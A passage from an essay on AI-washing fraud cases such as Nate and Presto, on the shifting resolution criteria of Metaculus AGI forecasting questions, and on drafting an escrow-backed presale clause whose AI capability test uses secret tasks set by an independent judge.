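US prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, brought parallel cases against Saniger on 9 April 2025. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, published by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, sets out the prosecutors' allegations. Saniger, who raised more than $40m, told investors that Nate could "transact online without human intervention" except in unusual "edge cases". The prosecutors allege that the share of purchases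 its AI completed was "effectively zero", and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders by hand. They also allege that before the 2021 holiday season he had engineers build simple bots, after repeatedly telling people that Nate did not use them.

Nate measured its automation rate on an internal dashboard, but Saniger allegedly restricted access to it and told employees that the figures were a trade secret. Investors asked questions before putting in money, and he answered them himself. An outside evaluator with a right to see the dashboard could have quickly settled what the rate was.

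Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. He pleaded not guilty in December 2025, and the court released him on a $250,000 bond and allowed him to live in Spain (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025). That is the latest reported step, so the allegations remained unproven in 2026.

The SEC had already settled a similar case with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto claimed its product eliminated the need for human order-taking. In January 2025 the SEC found that the vast majority of orders had needed human intervention. It ordered the company to commit no further violations but imposed no fine, partly because of Presto's poor finances. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the order closed the case.

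Debevoise's *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025) took the Nate charges as a sign that the Trump administration would keep pursuing companies that exaggerate their AI. Juries can be receptive to such cases. In August 2026 a California jury convicted Japheth Dillman, a cryptocurrency founder, of deceiving investors by claiming that an automated trading platform was already running (Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud*). His co-founder testified against him.

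All three cases concern claims about the present. A prosecutor can check a claim of "no human intervention" against a call centre's records, but would find it much harder to prove that an executive didn't believe a forecast. Enforcement therefore helps presale customers most when the seller declares success, because the promise then becomes a claim about what exists.

A penalty deters less when it is delayed. If the hypothetical company discounts future costs at 10% a year, a $900m penalty five years from now is equivalent to $559m today. Even with a 90% chance of that penalty, the expected cost of relabelling would be 0.9 × $559m + $200m = $703m, less than the cost of refunding. A smaller penalty imposed sooner might deter relabelling more.

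### A public question that fixed its rules in 2020

People who write forecasting questions have to define an achievement years before anyone can check it, so their questions are useful practice for writing AI contracts. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, users predict events and receive scores once the site "resolves" a question, or settles the answer. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), one of the site's best-known questions, requires a single "unified" system to meet four conditions.

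In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, argued that models had met three of them (Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026)).

| Condition | Model Mollick credited | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test good enough for the Loebner Prize's silver medal, by convincing judges that it is human | GPT-4.5 | The contest stopped running around 2020 |
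| Score at least 90% on a "robust version" of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests what a pronoun refers to | GPT-3 | OpenAI reported about 78% for GPT-3 on Winogrande, the version the question gives as an example |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, with "less than ten SAT exams" in the training data | GPT-4 | AI companies seldom disclose their training data |
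| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | None | The rules do not clearly rule out practice on similar games |

Mollick's list names three different models, while the rules require one system to do everything. That objection matters less now because newer models are far stronger than all three. The limit on SAT exams is a more lasting problem, because although it was a sensible way to stop a model from memorising the answers, outsiders can't check it unless a developer cooperates. Mollick returned to the subject in March (Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026)).

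The Turing test condition has held up worst. Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), as "Ambiguous". For the AI question, the site's administrators clarified that they would expect an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. Such a judge could identify most chatbots by asking how to make a chemical weapon, because a careful model refuses in a way few people would. A company could therefore make its model safer and more capable and still have it fail the test.

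The Metaculus question was still open in October 2026. Its median forecast was May 2027 in July 2025 and September 2027 by the second half of 2026. AI improved greatly in between, so forecasters may be predicting when somebody will satisfy the question's rules more than when a machine will have the abilities those rules are meant to test.

Metaculus has a harder companion question about "general" AI, and its rules did change. An earlier wording, in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, required an average of 90% on a broad knowledge test and at least 75% on every subject. A March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* requires only the average. The change made the question easier after people had forecast on it. Dropping the minimum is defensible, because researchers have found many wrong answers in the test's virology section, and a model shouldn't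 have to reproduce them. But a seller who loosened the terms of a paid promise this way would need the buyers' consent.

The earlier wording also allowed three ways to resolve the question: a direct demonstration, a vote by the question's author and two AI experts, or a "confident credible statement by its developers". The last would be a poor rule for a presale because it lets the party that gains from success announce it.

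### Fixed tests and flexible ones

A precise test stops measuring the intended ability once someone finds another way to pass it. Every task in the two Metaculus questions is fairly short, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to manage a month's office work. A developer with money at stake would also train for those tasks. The play-money Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that a system that isn't really AGI would satisfy the harder question. The market was tiny, so that figure is weak evidence, but the worry is reasonable.

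Leaving the test open avoids this but gives someone discretion over the result. That same market resolves according to whether its author feels comfortable calling the system AGI. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* used a broad definition, an ability to learn and solve problems "much like a human being", and traders argued about what it covered. Such discretion is tolerable when the stake is play money, but a seller with the same discretion over $800m would be free to relabel what it had built. People resent loose criteria even on forecasting sites, and Alexander (2026) complained in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they were "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria".

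A contract can fix the test and still allow amendments if the payer agrees. Each buyer should be able to refuse a change, and the old test should still apply to buyers who don't respond. If 60,000 buyers accept the new wording and 40,000 don't, the seller may have to run two tests. That is a nuisance, but it gives the seller a reason to propose changes that buyers would want. A company and an investor can simply renegotiate, as Microsoft and OpenAI did.

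Secret tasks make it harder to train for the test. The judge writes them at the time of sale, deposits a sealed copy with someone else and publishes a few samples so that buyers know roughly what to expect. A company that runs its model on its own servers can record each task during the test, so the judge should use new tasks for any second attempt. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tries to solve a related problem by testing models on obscure games that are unlikely to be in their training data.

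For some products, the contract can specify how the judge will choose the test tasks, rather than listing the tasks themselves. A driving test could use 200 trips chosen at random from those that owners in a named city took the week before. The test would cover current roads, and the maker could not prepare for a particular route. The test might become easier or harder as traffic changes, but neither side would control that.

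The judge also needs some discretion, preferably narrow, for cases nobody foresaw. In a consumer presale, the judge could refuse a pass if the seller had trained on the secret tasks, but could not lower the pass mark. This one-sided rule suits contracts where the seller gains from an early pass. It would be unfair in a contract like Microsoft's, where the investor gained from delay and could use the same power to block a pass indefinitely.

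### A model clause

The clause below covers a fictional phone assistant that will shop online and that its maker sells in advance for $60. An assistant that succeeds on 85% of online purchases would have about a 3% chance of passing a single run of this test, while one that succeeds on 93% would have about a 96% chance. Lawyers would need to adapt the wording to local law.

> The Seller promises an assistant that, on the Buyer's request, finds a named product on a shop's website, orders the correct version and pays for it. No person working for the Seller may complete or correct any step. The Judge is [named organisation], which has no other business with the Seller and receives a fixed fee before the test, whatever the result. The Judge will give the assistant 200 purchases, drawn at random from 1,000 secret tasks that the Judge sealed before the sale. The Judge will use the phone model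 sold to the Buyer and the software available to all Buyers. The assistant passes if it completes at least 180 purchases, and unclear results count as failures. The Seller may request one retest, with different tasks. The Seller will give the Judge the logs it needs to check for human help, and the Judge will publish the score and the reasons for any refusal. The assistant must pass by 31 December 2028. A launch, a new product name or the delivery of other features does not count as a pass. An escrow agent holds the Buyer's $60 and pays it to the Seller when the assistant passes. If the assistant has not passed by that date, the agent will return the $60 with interest within 30 days, and the Buyer does not have to file a claim. The Seller may change this clause only with the Buyer's separate written consent, which silence does not give, and may not withhold updates from a Buyer who refuses.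 If a shop closes or changes its website, the Judge may replace the affected task with one of the same kind and difficulty. If the Judge cannot run the test at all, the Buyer receives the same refund.
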